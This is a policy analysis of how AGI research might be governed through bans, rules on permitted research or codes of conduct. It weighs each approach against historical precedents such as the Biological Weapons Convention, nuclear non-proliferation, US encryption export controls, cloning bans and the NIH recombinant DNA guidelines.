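# Bans, rules on permitted research, and codes of conduct for research into artificial general intelligence

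## The three approaches and what counts as working

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people on most intellectual tasks. Some researchers and legislators think work towards it is dangerous enough to need control, which could take three broad forms. A state can ban the research and punish anyone who continues it. It can instead set binding rules on which research may go ahead, under what conditions and with whose approval. Or researchers, professional bodies and companies can adopt codes of conduct, which carry no legal penalty if broken.

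*Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, lists examples of all three approaches (pauses on development, licensing regimes and safety practices inside laboratories), along with controls on the inputs to AI and new international institutions. A government could combine the three by banning a narrow class of experiments, licensing a wider class around it and leaving the rest to the judgement of universities. But bans, licences and codes fail in different ways, so the success of one is weak evidence that the others would work.

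### AGI, superintelligence and research

A rule about AGI needs a definition of AGI, and the literature contains dozens of conflicting ones. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the same system can qualify as AGI under one definition but not another. When a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, other researchers largely accepted the team's account of what the model did but disagreed about whether it amounted to general intelligence.

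A lawmaker's choice of definition matters because definitions of AGI set different standards. Surveys of experts often use "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as systems that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires a system to match or exceed the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's mental skills. It 
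takes ten equally weighted abilities from a psychometric theory of human intelligence and scores models on tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57% overall but zero for storing new long-term memories.

A system with full marks on nine abilities and the same zero on memory would score 90%. If it still did most jobs well by using written notes in place of memory, it would fall under a ban on high-level machine intelligence but not under a ban on systems that score 100%.

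*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human level" cannot ground a theoretical definition because it has no fixed reference group. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has settled on a list of tasks or a way to add up the results. This objection is probably right about theory but less damaging to law, since courts regularly use loose comparators such as the "reasonable person". Under a loose definition, however, a researcher cannot tell beforehand whether her project is legal, and a cautious one will avoid some research that the legislature meant to allow.

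Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines than itself. Most current draft bans name superintelligence rather than AGI, but the name doesn't reliably show what a draft covers. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced one such ban in the US Congress on 3 September 2026, with Representative Greg Casar as co-sponsor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A system that only matches people is AGI, so the bill would ban AGI as well.

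Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. It is distinct from research on safety or on a single application, such as reading X-rays. The boundary is blurry because a method that makes a model follow instructions better can make it both safer and more useful.

Research also differs from the development and use that follow it. A researcher might test a better way to train a model at small scale, and a company might later apply that method in a large training run and release the model for customers to use. Many AI rules govern only the later stages. They cover training runs above a compute threshold (a set number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP), products on the market, or uses such as hiring and medicine. Such a rule can strictly regulate the finished system without restricting the original experiment or the paper that describes it.

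### Four parts of a rule

Any rule on research, voluntary or binding, has to specify what it covers, who it applies to, how breaches are detected and what happens after one. The three approaches typically do this as follows.

| | Ban | Regulation by description | Code of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A kind of research or system, named by its aim or by a stand-in such as training compute | Listed kinds of research, each with its own conditions | Whatever the adopters write in, often general principles |
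| Whom it binds | Everyone in the jurisdiction, or in the member states of a treaty | Often only licence holders, recipients of public money or projects above a certain size | Those who sign, and sometimes their members or staff |
| How a breach comes to light | Inspections, intelligence, informants | Applications and records that researchers must file, plus inspections | Self-reports, colleagues, journalists, sometimes an outside auditor |
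| What follows | Fines or prison | Loss of approval or funding, sometimes fines | Embarrassment, perhaps loss of a job or a membership |

This report uses "regulation by description" as a convenient label for any rules that specify permitted research, such as a licence, a condition on a grant, or a safety manual with legal force. The practical advantage over a ban is that researchers who need approval have a reason to come forward and describe their work, whereas under a ban anyone who means to continue has a reason to hide it.

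A moratorium is a halt meant to last until a set date or until a stated condition is met. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the summary of another US bill, quotes an example of each. An open letter of 2023 asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A later statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The 2023 letter also mixed approaches by asking the laboratories to stop voluntarily and asking governments to impose the halt if the laboratories did not stop quickly.

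### One small project under each approach

Suppose a doctoral student wants to test a new training method on eight chips at her university. She hopes it will let a language model learn the same material with less computation.

How a ban would affect her depends on the kind of limit it sets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains two kinds that would affect her very differently. One restricts training by the amount of compute. The drafters write that they would rather restrict training by what the finished system can do, but that compute is the proxy they have. They judge that models trained with about 10²² operations have so far appeared innocuous. If each of her eight chips manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they would take about 36 days of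 continuous running to reach that total, so a short test stays well below it.

A separate article of the draft restricts research into better algorithms, and it may forbid her project even though the treaty hardly restricts her chips. If her method works as she hopes, 10²² operations will produce a more capable model than they do today, and a threshold that was safe last year will allow a model that is unsafe. She would have to change topic if the article applied to her. An inspector would struggle to tell her eight chips from anyone else's if she carried on in private, but she could hardly publish the result or submit it as a thesis.

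Under regulation by description, she submits a proposal on a form. A board or a funder compares it with a list, then approves it, refuses it or attaches conditions, such as a cap on compute or a review of the results before she publishes them. This delays her by weeks or months. If she starts without approval, the university's records may reveal it and she may lose her grant. Much depends on whether the list describes her work at all. A method tested at small scale is hard to describe because nobody knows whether it matters at large scale until somebody tries it there.

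Of the three approaches, a code of conduct changes a researcher's work the least. Her department or a conference may ask her to think about harmful uses and write a paragraph on them, but she and her supervisor decide whether to go ahead. If she ignores the code, a reviewer may complain.

### The early debate

People debated how to govern AGI research before there were AI systems that made the question urgent, and the early debates already included all three approaches. In 2000, Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, argued for "relinquishment", the abandonment of technologies that could lead to AI beyond human control. To achieve this, he suggested that scientists and engineers take a kind of Hippocratic oath.

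McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued against both the goal and the oath in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He argued that a country that gave up AI alone would hand an advantage to worse-behaved rivals. A worldwide agreement would face the obstacles that had defeated nuclear disarmament and be even harder to verify. Building a nuclear bomb requires substantial infrastructure and relatively few technologies, whereas people could pursue strong AI by many routes, in a garage or an ordinary college. He doubted that a state could enforce a ban even on its own residents. He thought many scientists would refuse the oath because they did not share Joy's fears, governments would override it for defence, and industry would pay people to ignore it. Even a scientist who wanted to keep her word would have trouble, because she could not predict which discoveries would advance AI in the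 long run.

McGinnis was nearly as doubtful about detailed regulation. He thought the government did not know enough to write clear requirements for a safe AI project, or even to define the desired result well enough to offer a prize for it. He instead proposed grants modeled on those of the US National Institutes of Health, with panels of computer and cognitive scientists choosing projects that would advance AI and build in safeguards.

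The point about garage research is the part of McGinnis's argument that has aged. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, a short overview of the debate, cites Scherer's 2015 reply that large companies and government bodies were becoming more prominent in AI research, which made the field easier to regulate than McGinnis allowed. This is a good answer for large training runs, but it does little to address a student working with eight chips.

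Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) took the opposite side in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. They argued that AGI research without careful safety design in advance is unethical, and proposed review boards like those for medical research, which they believed had proved able to regulate experiments despite limited formal power. Experts would read each proposal and decide whether it was narrow AI or might lead to AGI. Narrow work would proceed, while possible AGI work would face measures ranging from supervision to funding limits to a partial or complete ban. The scheme therefore regulates research by description, with a ban as its strictest measure.

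The scheme depends on experts sorting research correctly, but McGinnis's last objection to the oath, that scientists cannot foresee which discoveries will matter, also applies to scientists on the boards. Yampolskiy and Fox gave mail sorting and spellchecking as examples of plainly narrow research. Those examples were reasonable at the time, but a single general-purpose language model can now do both, and a proposal to improve its spelling might also improve many of its other abilities. The LessWrong overview cites Kaushal and Nolan (2015), who objected that rules on AGI development give a speed advantage to any project willing to skirt them. Their remedy, like McGinnis's, was public money for projects that meet set criteria.

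Nobody in these exchanges wrote down what a ban would forbid. The blogger tsvibt tried to in a 2024 post, *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, and reported asking between five and ten people, some with knowledge of policy, none of whom had thought about the question. The post suggests that a law could make it illegal to write an AGI, to pay someone whose job description explicitly mentions making one, or to conspire to write one.

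One objection is that nobody can define "trying to write an AGI", but tsvibt replies that criminal law already depends on states of mind. A killing is murder only if the killer meant it. The comparison helps only partly, because a murder also leaves a body, while an attempt at AGI may leave only code with an innocent description. In the same post, tsvibt concedes this with the example of a "generalist scientist tool-AI", whose builders could plausibly deny that they were making an AGI.

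The post also claims that a ban people can evade would still slow the work, because researchers generally want to publish and want their society to think well of what they do. The post has no data for this, and its author disclaims any expertise in policy, but the claim can be tested against past bans. If it is true, pointing to evasion, as McGinnis did, is not enough to show that a ban is futile.

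### Five tests of success

People who disagree about whether a past rule "worked" are often measuring different things. Five questions keep them apart.

1. Adoption: did a body with authority enact the rule, or did the people it addresses sign it? Timing matters here. Goertzel and Pitt suggested in 2012 that governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that made the prospect obvious to everyone, and that full AGI might then arrive sooner than negotiators could finish a treaty.
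2. Compliance: do the people bound by the rule follow it? Observers tend to overrate this, because they count only the breaches they find, and because a rule that demands almost nothing gets excellent compliance.
3. Effect on the dangerous work: did less of it happen, or did it happen later or more safely, than it would have without the rule? Perfect compliance can go with no effect at all if the work moves abroad, or from a university that the rule binds to a company that it does not.
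4. Durability: does the rule survive when the work becomes profitable, when a rival pulls ahead, or when the technology outgrows the wording? A compute threshold needs regular revision for this reason, and the draft treaty provides for it.
5. Cost to harmless work: what did the rule delay or prevent that posed no danger? If the student's method turns out to be a minor economy of no use to anyone building AGI, her lost months belong here.

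A rule seldom does well on all five criteria. Broad rules tend to be better at limiting dangerous work, but they also tend to place a greater burden on everyone else. The codes of conduct that are easiest to get signed are usually those that require the least.

### The counterfactual problem

A rule's effect on dangerous work matters most and is the hardest to measure, because no one can observe what would have happened without the rule. If nobody does a kind of dangerous work, the rule may have prevented it, or the work may never have attracted researchers.

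The error can be large. Suppose forty laboratories use a risky technique, a government bans it, and five years later four still use it. The ban appears to have stopped thirty-six. But if a cheaper technique came along in the meantime, and thirty of the forty would have switched to it anyway, the ban accounts for only six. If two of those six moved the work to another country, the ban stopped only four.

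Comparing numbers before and after a ban can also make a ban that worked look like a failure. Suppose forty laboratories used a technique before the ban and forty use it afterwards, but the technique has become far more profitable and two hundred would be using it without the ban. The ban has then kept out 160 laboratories. Codes of conduct raise a milder form of the same problem, because companies tend to promise what they already intended to do, and their later good behaviour is then little evidence that the promise had any effect.

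Some kinds of evidence help show whether a rule stopped research that would otherwise have happened. A historian can look for projects that had money and staff but stopped when the rule took effect, or for applicants whom a board refused. Comparing places that had the rule with similar places that did not also helps, though a country that bans something may have been less interested in it to begin with. If people rush back into the work when a rule lapses, that suggests the rule had been holding them back.

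McGinnis pointed out in 2010 that AI research, unlike most nuclear weapons research, leads to lucrative applications in many fields. Past bans can therefore teach us most about AGI when they prohibited work that capable people had the money, knowledge and desire to continue.

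## Historical bans on research and knowledge

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a few months after its leaders approved a huge expansion of their germ-weapons programme. This was a hard test for a ban, because the leaders wanted the weapons and had the money and scientists to develop them. The convention failed to stop them for two decades.

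The treaty, formally the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological … Weapons* (1972), came into force in 1975. Members may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", or the weapons to deliver them. The treaty has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a web page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Whether work is banned depends on its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and nobody can tell the purpose by looking at the anthrax.

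The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC) does not list research among its forbidden acts. British drafts from 1969 and 1970 had banned research "aimed at production of the kind prohibited". *Development of the BTWC* (2024), a set of University of Bradford lecture slides, reproduces the clause from a book by Nicholas Sims, who wanted the treaty's members to revive it. Sims acknowledged that nobody could tell at what point a line of research would become prohibited, but thought the clause would at least put the burden of proof on the researcher. A ban on AGI research would face the same difficulty in identifying that point.

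The United States and the Soviet Union settled the final wording of the Biological Weapons Convention between them, and UNODA dates their identical drafts to 5 August 1971. Leitenberg (2014), a historian of the Soviet programme, told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the two countries deleted both the research ban and on-site verification from the British text. The British minister Joseph Godber gave a different account at the time. He told the House of Commons that the main difference was the loss of an explicit ban on use and of a procedure for complaints of use that involved the UN Secretary-General (Hansard, 1971). He did not mention research. If Godber was right about what the procedure covered, the British draft would probably have missed the Soviet programme too, because investigators called in after an attack would not find a factory whose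 weapons had never been used.

A right to complain to the UN Security Council survived, but the Soviet Union held a veto there. No member filed a complaint until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine and the Council declined to investigate.

The Soviet programme dated from 1928. Its expansion added genetic engineering and a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which made vaccines and medicines and used them to hide weapons work. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites across Biopreparat and three ministries. They included at least seven or eight plants that could together have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of being ordered to. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the standard history,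 puts the staff at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support workers, while the Federation of American Scientists estimates a peak of 25,000 to 32,000. The lower figure covers only 20 to 30 laboratories, which may explain much of the gap.

Some of the push for the programme came from scientists. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) writes that Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and that biologists promoted genetic engineering to the military in order to bring it into Soviet science at all. The treaty gave them no reason to fear discovery. In 1980, at the first conference to review the treaty, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain submitted a joint paper that judged genetic engineering unlikely to create compelling new motives for making illegal weapons. By then, Soviet laboratories had been using genetic engineering to develop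 such weapons for most of a decade.

The lack of inspection also meant that neither side could prove its own good behaviour or test its suspicions of the other. The United States had renounced germ weapons in November 1969, yet for more than a year afterwards the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American programme continued. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not affect Moscow's decision to cheat. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that he and Zilinskas were less sure in their book, where they wrote that the campaign may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped.

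Outsiders got their one large clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. Proof came in October 1989, when the director of a major weapons laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, but Leitenberg reports that he left the officers who ran it in their posts. Russia agreed that September to open its military laboratories to visits, then dragged out the talks on how to do so until they ended in 1996. Under Vladimir Putin, Zilinskas writes, senior officials have again claimed that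 the programme was purely defensive.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the late 1990s drafting a protocol to add inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001. Ambassador Donald Mahley argued, in the US statement quoted by Dando and Whitby (2025), that methods which worked for other weapons would not work for biological ones, and that the protocol would do little to deter a cheat. The United States also feared for its biodefence programmes and drug companies. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, most other governments disagreed and thought the protocol could raise confidence in compliance while protecting trade secrets. Later that year John Bolton, the head of the US delegation, declared the protocol dead and accused six states of breaches. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes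 that two of the six were not full members. The convention still has no inspection body, according to Prior's *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026).

The convention scores about as well as a treaty can on adoption, the first of the five tests. Compliance was terrible in the case that mattered most, and nobody knows how well states comply now. The US State Department believes that North Korea has an offensive programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025), and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the department also has concerns about China, Russia and Iran. These are one government's judgements, and there is no inspectorate to confirm or refute them.

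It is hard to find evidence that the Biological Weapons Convention reduced dangerous research. Britain and the United States, the two countries that clearly ended their weapons programmes, did so before the treaty existed. It may have discouraged smaller states from starting programmes, or the United States from restarting its own, but the Soviet programme shows that it could not do so reliably. The treaty has stayed relevant as technology has changed because it bans a purpose, and review conferences have repeatedly confirmed that it covers genetic engineering and later developments. It has done little to hinder harmless work, since it allows vaccine research and biodefence, but this also allowed the Soviet agency Biopreparat to disguise its weapons work as civilian research.

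### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US delegate, presented the United Nations with the first plan to control nuclear weapons. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors. It would also do its own research on atomic explosives, partly so that it could tell dangerous work from harmless work. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first and refused to surrender its veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949. The plan was never adopted, so its controls were never tried.

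The Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed in 1968 and in force from 1970, recognised five nuclear powers and obliged them to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promised not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in return kept an explicit right to peaceful nuclear research. Physicists in these countries can therefore study fission freely, but their governments cannot legally use the results to build a bomb.

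Inspection is possible because a bomb needs material that is scarce and hard to make. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and weapons designers want a concentration of around 90%. The IAEA assumes that 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form could be enough for one bomb. Even a plant that wasted nothing would have to process about three and a half tonnes of natural uranium to get that much, and a real plant needs roughly six. This takes a mine or a supplier, a conversion plant and halls of centrifuges. Making plutonium instead takes a reactor and a plant to dissolve its spent fuel. Member governments declare their material, and inspectors compare the declarations with their own measurements, seal containers, install cameras and take swabs for stray particles. These checks would not reveal a bomb design, but they don't need to, because a design is useless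 without the material.

One weakness of the audit is that it begins with what the government declares. Iraq, a treaty member, worked secretly on enrichment during the 1980s while inspectors visited the declared part of the same nuclear complex. Inspectors learned the extent of this work only after Iraq lost a war in 1991. The IAEA responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites in states that accept it. Ordinary safeguards did better in North Korea, where laboratory analysis in 1992 contradicted the government's account of its plutonium. But detection did not stop North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and went on to build a sophisticated nuclear arsenal, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* recounts.

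India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. South Africa built some before it joined, then dismantled them. Counting North Korea and the original five nuclear states, ten states have built nuclear weapons in eighty years, though dozens could have. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study of how governments handled earlier technologies, contrasts this total with President Kennedy's fear that there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states by the 1970s.

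Kennedy's guess is a poor baseline, though, and the treaty does not explain all of the difference. North Korea is the only member that built a bomb after joining, but this is weak evidence of the treaty's effect because the governments most determined to have a bomb mostly stayed out. Better evidence comes from programmes that had staff and money and then stopped. South Korea gave up a weapons effort in the 1970s and Taiwan another in the 1980s, both under pressure from the United States, on which they depended for their defence. The treaty gave the United States a standard to enforce and the inspectors gave it some of the facts, but a country without such a patron might have carried on.

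The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted well. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, even though the five recognised nuclear powers have kept their arsenals. The treaty probably placed only a modest burden on harmless work, since members kept their reactors and their research, though they accepted a good deal of paperwork and intrusive inspections. Vermeer thinks that Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that spread civil nuclear technology, probably sped up proliferation, though it also helped to create the system of controls.

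### Restricted Data

The United States also tried to ban the spread of nuclear knowledge. Physicists had kept some fission results out of journals by agreement in 1939 and 1940, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced these agreements with criminal law. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covered information the government had not chosen to release about designing, making and using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material to generate power.

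Unusually, information in this category is secret under the law from the moment it exists, whoever thinks of it, even if no official has classified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A physicist who worked out a bomb design using only published textbooks could commit a crime by giving it to a friend.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government asked a federal court to block publication. Judge Robert Warren disliked prior restraint, which means blocking speech before it is published, but he weighed it against the risk of nuclear war and granted a preliminary injunction in March.

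The injunction lasted six months. During that time, opponents of secrecy found a report with sensitive weapons data on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in bombs, wrote a letter that set out much the same design as Morland's, and a Wisconsin newspaper printed it on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and Morland's article came out in November. Because the case ended, no appeals court decided whether the United States may treat a private citizen's own deductions as born secret.

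The 1946 Act did little at first to hold back rivals. Soviet spies had already taken much of what they needed from the wartime project. Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs, was cut off by the law but built its own by 1952. The government has rarely prosecuted anyone for disclosing Restricted Data, which makes compliance hard to judge. The threat of prosecution may have worked very well, or few people outside government may have had anything worth disclosing. The law is still in force, but its effect is hard to separate from that of controls on nuclear material. Morland's article did not lead to a wave of hydrogen bombs, most likely because a reader would still have needed the plutonium.

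### Cryptography

The United States' restrictions on encryption were a ban on knowledge that did not depend on any scarce material. From the 1950s the country classed encryption as a munition, in the same legal category as tanks, and anyone who exported it without a licence risked prison. This affected almost nobody at first, because nearly all users were governments. In 1976 the academics Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and businesses began to need encryption.

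Vermeer recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, asked the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research, but failed. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers was then warned that a planned symposium would break the arms-export rules. The press portrayed this as harassment, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the NSA began to discuss its concerns in public instead, which persuaded academics to accept a limited security review for a while.

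The internet ended that truce. The export rules limited the software that American companies could freely sell abroad to weak keys, often 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 networked workstations to try enough of them to break a message in three and a half hours. Banks and online shops needed longer keys, since each extra bit doubles the work of breaking one, and foreign companies were free to sell them. Meanwhile, the programmer Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a strong encryption program that reached the internet and spread around the world. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of him after three years.

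In 1993 the government proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls strongly but leave a spare key for officials with legal authority. Companies and civil liberties groups opposed it, and it had failed by 1996. That year a panel of the National Academies concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm, and President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's less restrictive export rules. In January 2000 his administration dropped most of the remaining export limits on retail and openly published encryption software.

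The court rulings that campaigners often credit with this outcome were narrower than their reputation suggests. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued after the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program and a paper describing it. In 1996 a federal district court in California held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. It later struck down the licensing scheme as applied to him. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in 1999, by two votes to one, mainly because the rules gave officials wide discretion without firm deadlines or proper review by a court. The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so Bernstein's victory left no binding appellate precedent.

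Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him that he could freely export a textbook chapter with the code printed in it but needed a licence to post the same code online. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the export rules. It noted that code also makes computers do things, so the government may regulate it for reasons unrelated to the ideas in it, possibly including national security. A year later the Second Circuit, another appeals court, accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

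For AI, the Bernstein and Junger cases would help a researcher who wants to publish an algorithm more than a company that wants to run one. A law against training a model above some amount of compute restricts what people do with machines, and neither Bernstein nor Junger asked for a right to run anything. The courts also didn't consider model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained system, which programmers don't read for ideas. A rule that forbade a student to publish her training method would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge. If she described the method in plain English, her case would be stronger than Bernstein's or Junger's.

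Vermeer judges that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although the determined users who most worried the agencies could still get it. The controls therefore mainly restricted people who posed no threat, which is a bad result for a security rule. American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals. Ordinary users got weaker protection, and engineers built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into common standards, where attackers could still exploit them years after the rules had ended. The ban did not last once a large industry needed what it forbade, and it probably did more damage to harmless work than any other ban described here.

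### Human cloning and heritable genome editing

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and legislators moved quickly to prevent human cloning. A 1998 Council of Europe protocol banned human reproductive cloning in the states that ratified it. The British government thought its existing embryo law covered cloning, but the High Court ruled in November 2001 that it did not, because the law defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation and cloning involves none. Within three weeks Parliament passed a new ban, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. In 2005 the UN General Assembly could agree only on a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The United States has never passed a federal ban, though several states have their own.

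No one has credibly shown that a cloned child exists. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in December 2002 that one had been born, but never produced the evidence. The bans on cloning children therefore appear to have held. However, there are no credible cases from places without a ban either, and the United States has no federal law against it, which is reason to doubt that the bans did much to prevent cloning. Doctors have other reasons not to try. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and a doctor who attempted the same with women would face many miscarriages and perhaps badly ill infants, to supply something very few people want.

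Editing an embryo's genes so that later generations inherit the change is more tempting, because it might prevent inherited disease. The Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention forbids it in the countries that have ratified the convention. The United States gets a similar result indirectly. Since December 2015, Congress has included a clause in the annual budget that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application for a trial. Chinese ministry guidelines from 2003 forbade researchers to implant an edited embryo but set no criminal penalty.

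He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, nonetheless used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos from couples in which the man had HIV, to try to disable a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child the following year. A journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, rather than an inspector, discovered the trial in a public register in November 2018, and He Jiankui then announced the twins' births in online videos. Several other scientists, some of them abroad, had known of his plans and, as Vermeer points out, did not stop him.

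A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui in December 2019 to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. Since no law made embryo editing a crime, it convicted him of practising medicine illegally. It also punished two colleagues and found that the group had forged ethics review documents. China then amended its criminal code. Since March 2021, implanting an edited or cloned human embryo has been a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. Ethics guidelines issued in 2024 repeat that researchers may not use heritable genome editing in the clinic.

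Many countries have adopted such rules, though the rules vary from country to country. The only publicly confirmed breach led to the birth of three children, and nobody is known to have repeated it since the trial. It is hard to say whether the penalty deterred others, because most scientists in the field already thought the experiment reckless before the conviction. The rules have not yet been tested by a profitable market for embryo editing, but they may be soon, since an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 to study whether the procedure can be made safe.

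The American budget clause also blocks work that most people would want. Its wording covers mitochondrial donation, in which doctors use part of another woman's egg to spare a child a severe inherited disease, so American clinics cannot apply to try the technique. Britain chose to license it in 2015, and doctors in Newcastle reported in 2025 that eight babies had been born after its use.

### What a single case can prove

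A single case can refute a claim that something never happens, but these histories cannot show how often bans succeed. There are ten nuclear powers and not forty, which is evidence against the view that no ban can restrain a weapon states want. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, is a reason to doubt that governments will keep the treaties they sign. These cases were recorded because they were important or because something went wrong, so a ban that quietly worked on a technology nobody now remembers would not be among them.

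Judgments about whether a ban worked also depend on which violations have come to light. In September 1989 the Biological Weapons Convention had well over a hundred members and no proven violator among the great powers, so a fair-minded scholar could have called it a success. The next month Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet laboratory, defected to Britain and revealed that the Soviet Union had a large secret biological weapons program.

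## Historical rules that described which research was allowed

Governments worried about a field of science more often write rules describing which research is allowed than ban the whole field. Someone then has to decide whether a particular experiment fits the description. Some rules relied on lists of restricted work, others on a numerical limit that anyone could check or on a committee that judged each project, and most combined these methods. The most useful evidence comes from scientists who wanted to do research that a rule only just covered or only just missed.

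### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA that copies itself inside another, usually a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some feared they might accidentally create a new disease. After a voluntary pause and a conference at Asilomar in California, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976 for everyone it funded.

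*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes two scales of containment. The physical scale ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory that followed good practice, to P4, an isolated facility of the kind built for the most dangerous germs. The biological scale ran from EK1 to EK3 and measured how poorly the bacteria and their foreign DNA would survive if they escaped. To reach EK2, a strain had to pass tests showing that the foreign DNA would survive outside the laboratory in no more than about one in a hundred million cells.

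The required containment depended on where the DNA came from. Random fragments of bird DNA required P3 and EK2. A researcher who first purified a single fragment to 99% and showed that it carried no harmful genes could drop one step on either the P or the EK scale. Random fragments of primate DNA, which might contain viruses that infect people, required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. No EK3 strain existed yet, so anyone who wanted to work with these fragments had to use one of the few P4 laboratories.

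Six classes of experiment were temporarily banned. Researchers could not use DNA from the more dangerous pathogens or insert genes for powerful toxins such as botulinum. They could not make a plant disease more virulent, release a modified organism outdoors, or give microbes a new drug resistance that might make a treatment less effective. They could not grow more than ten litres of a culture known to make something harmful unless the NIH's advisory committee made an exception. British guidelines of the same year did not ban any class of experiment outright.

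The scientist in charge made the first estimate of the danger. A committee at the university certified the laboratory, and the experts who reviewed NIH grant applications checked the estimate. Anyone who broke the rules could lose NIH money. Companies were free to ignore the guidelines, but Singer expected most to comply.

Privately funded scientists seem to have followed the guidelines voluntarily. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan found that they did, and counted only two real breaches in the whole field. However, the NIH did not inspect private laboratories, so the count includes only breaches that somebody happened to expose.

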